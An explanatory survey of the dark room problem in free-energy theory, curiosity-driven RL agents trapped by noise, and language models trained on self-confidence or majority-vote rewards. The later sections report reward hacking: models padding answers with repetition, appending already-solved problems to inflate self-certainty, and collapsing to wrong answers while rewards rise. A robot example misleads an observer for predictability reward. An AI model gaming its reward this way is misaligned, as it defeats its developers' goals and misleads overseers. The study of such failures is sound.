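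Pessimism makes this harder to avoid. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask friends to watch them. If predictions fulfil themselves through action, this one should make the person drink more, and the friends should help because they now expect it too. A defender could reply that the pessimistic prediction isn't precise enough to drive action. But then precision has to be high for the outcomes people want and low for the ones they fear, and the defender must still explain how the brain sets it without relying on desires.

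Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, defend the theory differently. They argue that leaving the room raises surprise for a while, but what the creature learns outside lets it avoid more surprise later. Sun and Firestone ask whether "later" means within a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They also point to people who reread a poem they know well, or who take one last exciting trip when terminally ill, though neither does much to improve anyone's long-run predictions. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that the approach may not explain poetry "in the details", because they see the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models and not itself a hypothesis.

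### The kitchen and the dark room

The quantity behind Seth and colleagues' reply is expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it, for a policy $\pi$ and a single future step, as

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\,D\big(Q(x\mid o)\,\|\,Q(x\mid\pi)\big).$$

The creature picks the policy with the lowest $G$. It uses $Q$ to predict what would happen under each policy, while $\tilde p(o)$ describes what it expects to observe in general, given the kind of creature it is. The theory treats $\tilde p$ as the creature's preferences, so the preference term is large when a policy leads to outcomes that are unlikely under $\tilde p$. The information term subtracts the expected information gain about the hidden state.

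Suppose a creature can stay in a dark room, where it always goes hungry, or go to a kitchen, where it finds food half the time. It can see whether the kitchen is stocked with one look. Since both outcomes are equally likely, that look provides $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of information, while staying in the dark room provides none.

Suppose a creature expects to be fed with probability 0.9. The room's score is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$. The kitchen's preference term is $-\tfrac12\ln 0.9 - \tfrac12\ln 0.1 = 1.20$, and subtracting the information leaves a score of 0.51. The creature goes to the kitchen because the kitchen has the lower score. The table repeats the calculation for other expectations.

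| Expected probability of being fed | Cost of the dark room | Kitchen, preference term only | Kitchen, total cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.51 | Kitchen |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.09 | Kitchen |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.51 | Dark room |

The creature in the last row expects hunger with probability 0.9 and starves in the dark, yet it minimizes expected free energy as correctly as the creature in the first row. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* argues that expected free energy solves the dark room problem elegantly, because humans don't expect to spend long in such a room, although a bat might. This explanation relies on the preferences in $\tilde p$, which the theorist has to supply.

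In the middle row, the information term lowers the chance of being fed that the creature needs to expect before it will leave the room, from above 0.5 to above 0.2. But the effect doesn't last. Once the creature has found the kitchen stocked, and if the kitchen stays that way, there is nothing left to learn there. A guaranteed meal then scores 1.20 and the dark room 0.36, and the creature prefers the lower score, so it returns to the dark room.

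### Does the information term follow from avoiding surprise?

Seth and colleagues say that the terms promoting exploration "arise naturally" from the mathematics. The usual argument is that a creature which minimizes free energy now must also choose policies that it expects will minimize free energy later. Three of the four authors of that reply, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, tested the argument in their own paper. They took the formula for present free energy and averaged it over future observations, changing nothing else. Put next to expected free energy, the result is

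$$\text{FEF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(x\mid o) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(x\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,x)\big].$$

FEF, the "free energy of the future", uses the creature's belief after the observation, as present free energy does. Expected free energy uses the belief from before it. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G = \text{FEF} - \text{information gain},$$

so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there by construction. In the kitchen, FEF is 1.20 for the creature that expects to be fed, and subtracting 0.69 gives the 0.51 in the table. Under FEF, the creature with an expectation of 0.3 would compare 0.78 for the kitchen with 0.36 for the room, and stay put.

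Millidge and colleagues also say that FEF actively discourages exploration, because it splits into a penalty for inaccuracy plus the information gain, now with a positive sign. Whether it does depends on how the theorist writes the preferences into the model. In the kitchen example, FEF equals the preference term, so it neither rewards nor penalizes information. Either way, the creature has no reason to look in the kitchen just to learn what is there.

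Subtracting the information gain also means that lowering expected free energy no longer limits surprise. Ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so lowering it limits how surprised the creature can be. But when the creature's inferences are accurate, expected free energy is below expected surprise, here 0.51 against 1.20. The creature could lower it further by looking at something more informative, without reducing its expected surprise.

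None of this refutes the claim that exploring helps later. A creature that expects to be fed can use what it learns in the kitchen to decide where to look tomorrow. But that is a reason to value information as a means, and how strong a reason it is depends on the creature's preferences and how far ahead it plans. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a proper derivation would need several connected time steps and an account of learning. They worked in discrete time and left open whether the continuous version of the theory could do better. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) contains a later formulation in terms of whole paths, which again yields expected value plus expected information gain. But rearranging a quantity into these parts doesn't by itself show that an animal must minimize it.

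Their own proposal is to minimize the divergence between the future the creature predicts and the future it desires. This gives the same values in the kitchen example, and the information term now comes from a principle that is easy to state. However, the new objective also favours situations where observations are hard to predict. A creature with no preference among nine pictures (a blank wall and the eight channels of the random television) will watch television, because the divergence is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ nats for the wall and only $\ln 9 - \ln 8 = 0.12$ nats for the television.

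If the hidden state includes the current channel, expected free energy has the same weakness as any other reward for information gain. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) therefore drops the term for information about the current state and keeps the term for information about the model's lasting parameters.

### Preferences or predictions?

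If preferences get the creature out of the room, it matters whether they are predictions. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the debate has treated two theories as one. One explains action through optimistic predictions, without separate desires. The other relies on expected free energy, and its standard computer models store preferred outcomes and beliefs about how the world works in separate tables. A creature that prefers red can therefore learn that everything around it is blue and still prefer red. Its preference guides what it does, and evidence about the world doesn't change it. The paper counts such a state as a desire, even if the theory calls it a prediction.

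A theorist could treat preferences as ordinary beliefs and let experience update them. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Sajid and colleagues that do this. A simulated agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to prefer obstacles. A creature that has gone hungry all its life would likewise come to expect hunger, which moves it from the first row of the kitchen table to the last.

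Gershman and Daw raised the same difficulty with examples that *The Problems with Prediction* repeats. They asked whether a wolf that comes upon a sudden glut of deer should eat only its usual amount, and whether someone who has always been poor should turn down a winning lottery ticket. Defenders can answer that a deeper expectation, such as staying fed, overrides the habit. But a lifetime of poverty doesn't teach such an expectation, so it has to come from evolution or something else. Junker and colleagues think the theorist must choose between a theory with only one kind of mental state and a theory that covers all human action.

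A creature's choices don't show whether it is acting on expectations or utilities. For any utility function $u(o)$, setting $\tilde p(o)$ proportional to $e^{u(o)}$ makes the preference term rank policies exactly as expected utility does. If the only outcomes are being fed and going hungry, an expected probability of 0.9 for being fed is equivalent to valuing a meal $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ units above hunger. Telling the two descriptions apart requires other evidence, such as whether a person's predictions and preferences change together.

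### From an objective to a brain

The dark room thought experiment can be used to answer a question about an objective without laboratory work. A single creature that minimizes surprise and stays in the room refutes the claim that minimizing surprise is enough to get a creature out, and the last row of the kitchen table describes such a creature. The calculation also shows where the missing assumption has to go. The same applies to simulated agents trained to minimize surprise, whose behaviour reflects the model their designers chose.

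We can learn much less about brains from the dark room problem. People leave dark rooms, but so would a free-energy minimizer with suitable expectations or a creature with ordinary beliefs and desires, so this behavior doesn't show whether brains minimize free energy. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, used a simulated agent to argue that the paradox comes mainly from assuming that agents need accurate models of the world. If they are right, a brain could minimize prediction error with a model that serves action but describes its surroundings poorly, though this doesn't establish that any brain does so.

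Klein (2020) argues in *Predictive Processing* that a theory can fit behaviour with great mathematical precision and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose you open your front door and find an elephant in the living room. On the standard account, the higher levels of the brain receive only the error in their prediction. If the error signal is a single bit, the brain needs many rounds of guessing to arrive at "elephant", which would take too long if the animal were an approaching lion. If the signal is detailed enough to correct the guess at once, it takes as much capacity as a direct description of the elephant, and sending the prediction down takes more. Klein accepts that smaller predictive models do well in areas such as motor control and early vision, where researchers can check the speed and capacity required one system at a time.

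## Experiments in simulated worlds: attraction to noise and the search for predictability

In a simulated world, researchers can choose which observations are random and then watch how a belief-based reward affects an agent in training. The first large test of this kind found few problems. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze.

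The researchers withheld the game scores and the signal that tells an agent its game has ended. That signal can reveal the task, since in a game like Breakout an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive. Without it, dying only returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because they could already predict the start and so earned little reward there.

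Curiosity alone often produced good play. The most successful version beat random play in 75% of the Atari games, and one agent reached 11 levels of Mario. In Pong, two curious agents rallied for so long that the emulator broke. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at placing new things along the path to success. In Breakout, each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, so an agent rewarded for unpredictable patterns scores points as a by-product. In games where scoring had little to do with novelty, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones.

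Burda and colleagues saw no sign of noise trapping their agents in these games, but their main measure was the game score, which can rise even while an agent is trapped. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later noticed this in videos of a curious agent playing Bank Heist, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and dropping dynamite on police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns, and the agent can't predict when the dynamite will explode. The agent kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so its score rose even as it covered less and less of the maze.

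### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues deliberately created the noisy TV problem in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

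Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough, so the television did not always trap them permanently. These agents also earned a reward at the goal, which gave them a reason to leave the television once they had found the goal, whereas an agent with no other reward would have had no reason to leave.

One of the two methods in this test should have been able to ignore some kinds of noise, because it predicts *inverse-dynamics features* instead of raw pixels. These features come from a network trained to infer which action the agent took from the observations before and after it, so they describe what the agent can affect. Leaves blowing in the background don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

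This filter removes only noise that the agent doesn't influence, so it fails when the agent can change the television's channel with a remote control. The network can identify a button press only from the change of channel, so its features must encode which channel is showing. The next channel is still random, so the agent can't predict the features and earns a reward with every press.

### Disagreement between models

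Another remedy is to train several prediction models on the same data and reward the agent where they disagree. Suppose a pixel on the television is black or white with equal probability. After enough training, every model predicts a value halfway between, so the models agree and the reward vanishes even though each prediction is wrong. In an unexplored room, one model might predict a dark wall and another a bright one, so the agent is rewarded for going to look.

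Hou and colleagues tested this and several other methods on a simulated car in a valley. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 regions and counted how many the car visited. In a noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. The agent rewarded for disagreement visited 91% of the regions without noise, the highest average of any method, and 61% with it. An agent using inverse-dynamics features also visited 91% without noise, but only 13% with it.

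Disagreement therefore greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. Models that have seen only a few random readings can disagree about those too, so noise may still earn a reward early in training. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every model needs training. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023) that larger models are hard to train in groups and often settle on the same outputs too early. The reward would then disappear while the agent still had plenty to learn.

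### Novelty measured by a random network

*Random network distillation* computes a reward without predicting the future. A network with fixed random parameters turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to produce the same list. The reward is the difference between the two lists. It shrinks for observations the second network has seen often and stays high for unfamiliar ones.

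In random network distillation, the correct prediction for a given observation never changes, so an agent would eventually stop earning a reward for watching a television with eight fixed pictures. But a screen that shows new random pixels every time keeps producing unfamiliar observations. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next game frame with a random photograph. Random network distillation did well without this action but badly with it. The researchers concluded that the method remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new observations.

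Jarrett and colleagues separated several kinds of noise in a small maze. The agent could see only nearby squares, and the researchers counted how many of four markers it reached.

- With no noise, random network distillation reached all four.
- With blocks moving back and forth at random, it still explored the whole maze.
- When random pixels covered a quarter of its observations, it did worse.
- When the agent could summon the pixels by choosing to do nothing, it did much worse.

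In the third case, the agent still had a clear view three quarters of the time, whatever it did, but in the last case it could lose that view through its own choices.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured how long agents stay near noise by adding a random coordinate to their observations in one room of a four-room maze. An agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent trained to reach a single goal without a reward for novelty, even after it had found the goal.

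That ratio compares two different kinds of agent, so it doesn't isolate how much extra time the noise caused. Comparing the noisy run with the same agent in a quiet maze would have isolated it. The coverage figures are clearer evidence of wasted effort. The random coordinate increased the number of distinct states from 121 to 371, and random network distillation visited 91% of them, against 36% for the goal-directed agent. About two thirds of the 371 states differed from others only in a random number. Success rates fell modestly, by about 11% for random network distillation and 8% for the other agent.

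### Subtracting the estimated noise

If the trouble is that prediction error includes noise, a designer can try to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' network makes two predictions, the next observation $\hat s$ and the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ it expects around that prediction. For a single pixel with true value $s$, the reward is

$$r = (s-\hat s)^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

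where $\eta$ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The network learns both predictions by minimizing

$$\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2.$$

A large predicted variance shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty for errors on a noisy pixel. It also increases the second term, which is weighted by $\lambda$. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error divided by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are both 1, the subtraction then cancels the error on average, and the agent earns no reward on average by watching the television. In Mario and Space Invaders the researchers set $\eta$ to 2, so an agent whose network had fully adjusted to the television would lose reward by watching it.

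But the same calculation applies to errors that come from ignorance. If a pattern is regular but hard to learn, the network can classify its current errors as noise before it has learned the pattern, and the agent loses its incentive to keep exploring it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may subtract more than the noise. Its variance estimates may also be unreliable in the unfamiliar places that a curious agent is meant to explore.

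The method worked well in the paper's own tests. In mazes of four and six rooms, the agent had an action that replaced about half of its next observation with random values. Having this action greatly reduced the number of states an ordinary prediction-error agent visited, but hardly affected the agent that subtracted noise. The method also did best in Mario and Space Invaders when the agent could bring up photographs, although random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features outperformed it when the agent couldn't. In Bank Heist, subtracting noise got the agent out of its loop, and the car covered more of the maze but scored fewer points.

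In Hou and colleagues' valley, by contrast, the same method visited 33% of the regions when there was no noise and only 13% when there was. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had tuned the settings for their own tests, and Hou and colleagues were testing the method as a rival to their own, so neither result shows how well it works in general.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues take a different approach, which they explain with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who knows the rules bets on six and loses. They could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards they can infer that the die showed a number from one to five. That fully explains the loss, so another bet would teach them nothing about the game. Someone who didn't know the rules could not explain the loss this way and would have something to learn.

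Their agent tries to reconstruct each outcome instead of predicting it. One network takes the outcome and produces a summary of the chance events behind it. Another takes the agent's earlier state, its action and this summary, and tries to reproduce the outcome. Because the summary already accounts for chance, errors in the reconstruction reflect what the agent hasn't learned about the world.

The summary could just copy the outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave the agent with no curiosity. To prevent this, the training penalizes summaries that contain information about the agent's state and action. Chance events can be represented as independent of both, so a summary that depends on the state or action must include something the agent could have predicted. The agent's reward is the weighted reconstruction error plus this penalty.

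Jarrett and colleagues prove that with a suitable weight, this reward is never less than the divergence between the true behavior of the world and the agent's model of it. The reward also falls to zero once the networks reach their best settings, provided they can represent the world exactly. Ordinary prediction error is also never less than that divergence, but it never reaches zero on a television with random output. In practice, the researchers must approximate the penalty from samples, which weakens the guarantee.

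In the small maze, the agent with hindsight explored just as well when it could summon random pixels as when there was no noise, while the same agent without hindsight chose the noisy action endlessly. The researchers also made the controls unreliable in Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration game. There, the agent made no progress without hindsight or game scores, but explored most of the rooms with hindsight. When the controls worked normally, hindsight made no difference.

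In Bank Heist, the hindsight agent scored far more points than the version without hindsight, while Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise-resistant agent scored fewer points than the agent stuck in the loop. Both teams were trying to free an agent from the same trap. The score alone doesn't show which agent escaped, but Jarrett and colleagues used it as their measure of exploration in this game.

### Progress that comes from noise

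Schmidhuber's original remedy was to reward the model's improvement instead of its error. The simplest version compares the model's error on an observation before and after one training step on that observation. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this version in a world built to expose attraction to noise.

Their agent moves around a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, which a model can learn. Each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's average error on the learnable half. The table gives this error for each reward, averaged over five runs.

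| What earned a reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar patterns (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar locations (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

One-step progress did worse than random movement on average, and in four of the five runs. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to judging progress from a single observation, which is unreliable. The measure can also reward an agent for watching noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a pixel that is randomly 0 or 1, and the pixel is 1. A training step moves the prediction to 0.55, so the error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the agent earns 0.05. But the model is no better at predicting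 the next pattern. If the next pixel is 0, another step moves the prediction back down and earns the agent a similar reward, so the agent can keep collecting small rewards while the prediction stays near 0.5.

The table also compares two versions of random network distillation. The method was nearly useless when it measured the novelty of the patterns, and slightly better than random movement when it measured the novelty of locations. The number of locations is finite, so they eventually become familiar, while the random patterns never do. The choice of input mattered more here than the choice between random network distillation and random movement.

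### Measuring progress on new observations

Hou and colleagues' *learning progress monitoring* avoids payment for memorizing a single random pattern. Their main model predicts the next observation, and a second model learns how large the main model's errors used to be before its last round of training. The reward is

$$r = (\text{expected error of the earlier model}) - (\text{error of the current model}),$$

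with both errors on a logarithmic scale. The agent computes the second term on a new observation before the model trains on it, much like a held-out check. On the random pixel, the old and new errors are about equal, so the reward averages zero. Where the model has learned something that carries over to new observations, its error falls and the reward is positive.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that each is zero when the other is. The inequality doesn't establish that more reward means more information gain, although the paper suggests this by calling the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. One observation could have a higher reward than another and still provide less information, as long as each reward is at least that multiple of its own information gain. A reward that can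 exceed the information gain also leaves an optimizer room to raise it without learning more.

In the valley, Hou and colleagues' learning progress monitoring agent visited 77% of the regions when there was no noise and 67% when there was, the smallest drop of any method. The agent rewarded for disagreement visited 61% with noise, but results varied enough over five runs that this difference may not mean much. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, the learning progress monitoring agent visited the most positions in both noisy versions. An agent rewarded for distance from places already visited did slightly better in the version without noise. In Atari games, learning progress monitoring did best in four of the six combinations of game and noise setting, and adding noise reduced its score in Space Invaders by only 4%.

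Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader measure of progress. They ask how much each training step reduces the model's error on everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on its entire history after every step. But the sum over a whole run has a simple form. If the error on an observation is 6 at the time of the visit and 1 at the end of training, the improvements in between must add up to 5, however they were spread over time. Each visit therefore contributes

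$$(\text{error now}) - (\text{error at the end of training}).$$

The second term isn't known in advance, so another network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors that remain after each update of the main model. Bhaskara and Wang expect this to be easier than predicting the pattern, since the critic only has to learn how difficult each cell is. On random cells, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps.

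The agent had the lowest error of any method without access to the true noise level. It spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for an agent given the true noise level.

The agent's behavior partly corrects the critic's errors. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects more data for correcting the estimate. The opposite error may last longer, because if the critic classes a learnable cell as unlearnable, the reward there falls and the agent has less incentive to collect the data that would correct the mistake.

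### What the noisy worlds leave out

Bhaskara and Wang's grid can isolate the effect of a reward because almost everything else stays the same. Each agent has the same kind of prediction model, and the researchers know the exact noise level. They can check directly whether the model improved on the learnable cells instead of guessing from a game score. If a reward attracts an agent to noise in this grid, a complicated environment can't be the reason.

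The sharp division between learnable and random cells is also the grid's main limitation, because many things outside a laboratory mix pattern with chance. City traffic, for example, follows a daily rhythm that accidents disrupt, and a model may keep finding small regularities in it for years. In such cases, no one can give the critic the true noise level.

The evidence is thin in places. Jarrett and colleagues ran most of their experiments three times, but ran a broader test on ten difficult games only once. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method outside the grid. In all these experiments the estimator belongs to the agent, and none of the remedies was tested on an agent that could benefit from misleading someone else.

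### Rewarding an agent for familiar states

Agents given the opposite reward avoid noise. Berseth and colleagues tested a version, $\log p_\theta(s)$, that rewards the agent for being in familiar states. The estimate of which states are familiar, $p_\theta$, starts over in each episode. The agent also receives the current estimate as an input, so it can learn to act in ways that make its future states familiar.

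This produced capable behavior. In Tetris, a clear board changes less than one that is filling up, so the agent learned to clear rows. It eventually played without losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to avoid enemy fireballs, whose explosions are unusual events. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

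Agents rewarded for novelty behaved very differently in the same worlds. In Tetris they built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse over time. The humanoid jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. Agents trained with the same families of reward had played many Atari games well, so whether the behavior is useful depends heavily on how well the reward suits the world.

Berseth and colleagues measured this fit by comparing how much a novelty-seeking agent could raise the entropy of its states above that of random play with how much their own agent, which minimizes surprise, could lower it. In Tetris, novelty seeking added only 1.5 to the entropy of random play, while minimizing surprise removed 11.9. The blocks become disordered without any effort from the agent, and keeping them in order takes skill. In the Atari game Berzerk, novelty seeking added 17.2 and minimizing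 surprise removed only 2.9. Little happens in Berzerk unless the agent causes it, so an agent can keep its states familiar without learning much.

Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do poorly in most Atari games because it needs a world where doing nothing leads to surprise. The dark room does not meet this condition, since an agent that does nothing there encounters no surprises.

A reward for familiarity can still lead an agent to seek novelty. In one maze, enemies chased the agent until it reached a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The agent learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise at first but less afterwards. Minimizing surprise favored this strategy, but the agent discovered it only when the researchers added a bonus for exploration. A similar bonus helped the humanoid walk better on a treadmill.

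The designer can also change what counts as familiar. Before a game of Tetris, the researchers filled the agent's record with pictures of one arrangement, such as a box or a checkerboard, and the agent then placed its blocks to resemble that arrangement. This is a practical version of a point from the dark room debate, since the same formula produced different goals when the designer supplied different expectations. Berseth and colleagues add that behavior depends strongly on which observations the state includes. For example, an agent that doesn't observe an enemy won't find it surprising.

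### Making the world and oneself predictable

*Information Is Power* (Rhinehart et al., 2021) explores how an agent can also become more certain by controlling other things. Suppose a ball jumps at random among eight squares. An agent that watches it faces 3 bits of surprise at every step. If the agent pins the ball in a corner, the surprise drops to zero. A reward for low surprise therefore favors pinning the ball, whereas a reward for information about its current position favors leaving it free, because each jump creates another 3 bits to discover.

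Pinning the ball makes the agent's belief accurate, so an accuracy check would not detect a problem. But the result is not useful if people wanted to understand how the ball moves naturally, because the agent has stopped that movement. If the moving object is a person, the same reward encourages the agent to restrict what that person can do.

Finally, the agent can make *itself* predictable to an observer. People often want this from a robot that shares their space, because they need to know where it will go. But a reward for matching the observer's expectations can work against the robot's purpose when those expectations are wrong.

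Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering a package to room B. An observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to the robot going to room A and 0.2 to it going to room B. The designer adds a reward of $w\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the observer gave to the room the robot enters. Going to B earns $1 - 2.32w$, and going to A earns $-0.32w$. The robot delivers the package if $w$ is below 0.5, but goes to A if $w$ is higher.

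If the observer assumes that the robot always heads for its goal, seeing it enter A raises their belief that A was the goal from 0.8 to 1. They predicted the move well and are now certain, but they are more mistaken about the robot's task than before. An observer who knew about the extra reward could avoid this error, because a strongly rewarded robot would have gone to A whether or not A was its goal.

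## Training experiments: language models rewarded for their own certainty

Several recent training methods use a language model's own probabilities or repeated answers as the estimator, and reward confidence or agreement. The model can then earn a reward by producing outputs it was already likely to produce, much as a robot can earn one by doing what an observer expects.

Developers usually train a model to reason by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts whose final answers match an answer key. Experts must write the key for hard mathematics, and programming problems need thorough tests. As models approach or pass expert ability, fewer people can supply reliable answers. With a reward that needs no key, developers could train on any collection of questions, including ones nobody has solved.

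In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) base their case for rewarding confidence on the observation that language models tend to be less confident on difficult or unfamiliar problems. If confident answers are more often correct, rewarding confidence should favor correct answers. But training changes the model's confidence, so the correlation between confidence and correctness may not last.

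### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes its response $y$ to a question $x$ one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At position $t$ it computes a distribution $\pi_t$ over every token it could write next. For a response of $T$ tokens, two common rewards are

$$r_{\text{certainty}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D(U\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(\pi_t).$$

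The first, self-certainty, measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The second is the negative of the average token entropy. Both are high when the model strongly favors one next token.

The entropy reward and self-certainty can still behave differently. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. If the first rises to 99.7% and the others fall to 0.1%, the entropy reward grows by only 0.2 bits, because the entropy was already close to zero. Self-certainty grows by 2.5 bits, because it weights all four tokens equally and keeps growing without limit as the unlikely ones approach zero probability.

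The third reward looks only at final answers. The model answers the same question $N$ times, and each response earns

$$r_{\text{vote}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if its answer is the most common of the } N,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

None of these formulas contains the correct answer, unlike rewards for moving a belief toward a known one.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues call their self-certainty method Intuitor. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems, and compared the result with the same model trained on true answers or majority votes. Their benchmarks included GSM8K and MATH500 for mathematics, CRUXEval-O for predicting the output of code, and LiveCodeBench for writing working code.

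| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | CRUXEval-O | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

Training on self-certainty worked nearly as well as training on true answers for mathematics and better for code, although the training included no code. It also improved mathematics scores faster at first, possibly because self-certainty gives information about every token, while checking against an answer key gives one result per response. After ten updates, the Intuitor model scored 61.8% on the mathematics test, compared with 59.6% for the model trained on true answers.

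Part of the gain came from abilities the model already had but wasn't showing. A smaller version, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at first responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%. Coherent text probably earned more self-certainty than nonsense and let the model use what it had learned earlier. The reward contained no mathematics, so it is unlikely to have taught the model that much arithmetic.

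Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) got similar early results with majority voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on three collections of problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on separate competition problems as it had been before training. On two of the collections, voting roughly matched the peak accuracy reached with true answers. On the third, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

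### Rise and fall

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decline was specific to voting. They compared five rewards on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 DAPO problems. The rewards were the three above, the probability of the whole response, and the average log probability of the tokens the model chose. Accuracy rose and then fell under all five. With majority voting, the model at first kept pace with a copy trained on true answers, but then its accuracy dropped while its vote reward kept rising.

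He and colleagues tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, numbers of responses per problem and penalties for moving away from the original model. These choices affected when the decline began, but almost none prevented it. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways, which follow from their formulas.

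- *Brevity.* The probability of a response is a product, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens score 0.35 and a hundred score 0.00003. The model trained on this reward gave overly short answers.
- *Repetition.* Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length but lets easy text raise the score. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding 300 repeated tokens at 0.01 bits lowers the average to 0.13. Models trained on token entropy or average log probability padded their responses with repetition.
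- *Slow decline.* Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.

Zhao and colleagues found a more elaborate form of padding when they froze the estimator, scoring responses by the self-certainty of the original model instead of the model being trained. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. The extra text scored high on self-certainty, so responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the estimator was updated along with the policy, and they concluded that updating it prevents such exploitation.

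Later results make that conclusion doubtful for longer runs or other settings. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also computed self-certainty from the model in training, and training collapsed in every combination of model and subject they tried. Even a mathematics-specialized model working on mathematics lasted only about 200 steps. Their penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker (0.001 instead of 0.005), and other settings differed too, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the cause. But updating the estimator along with the model was not enough to keep training stable.

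### Right working, final answer 0

Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority voting. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it correctly calculated that preparing a sugar solution of a given strength with 100 grams of water takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave its final answer as 0. On another question, about the top speed of a wheel driven by one torque and slowed by another, it derived the right formula and again answered 0.

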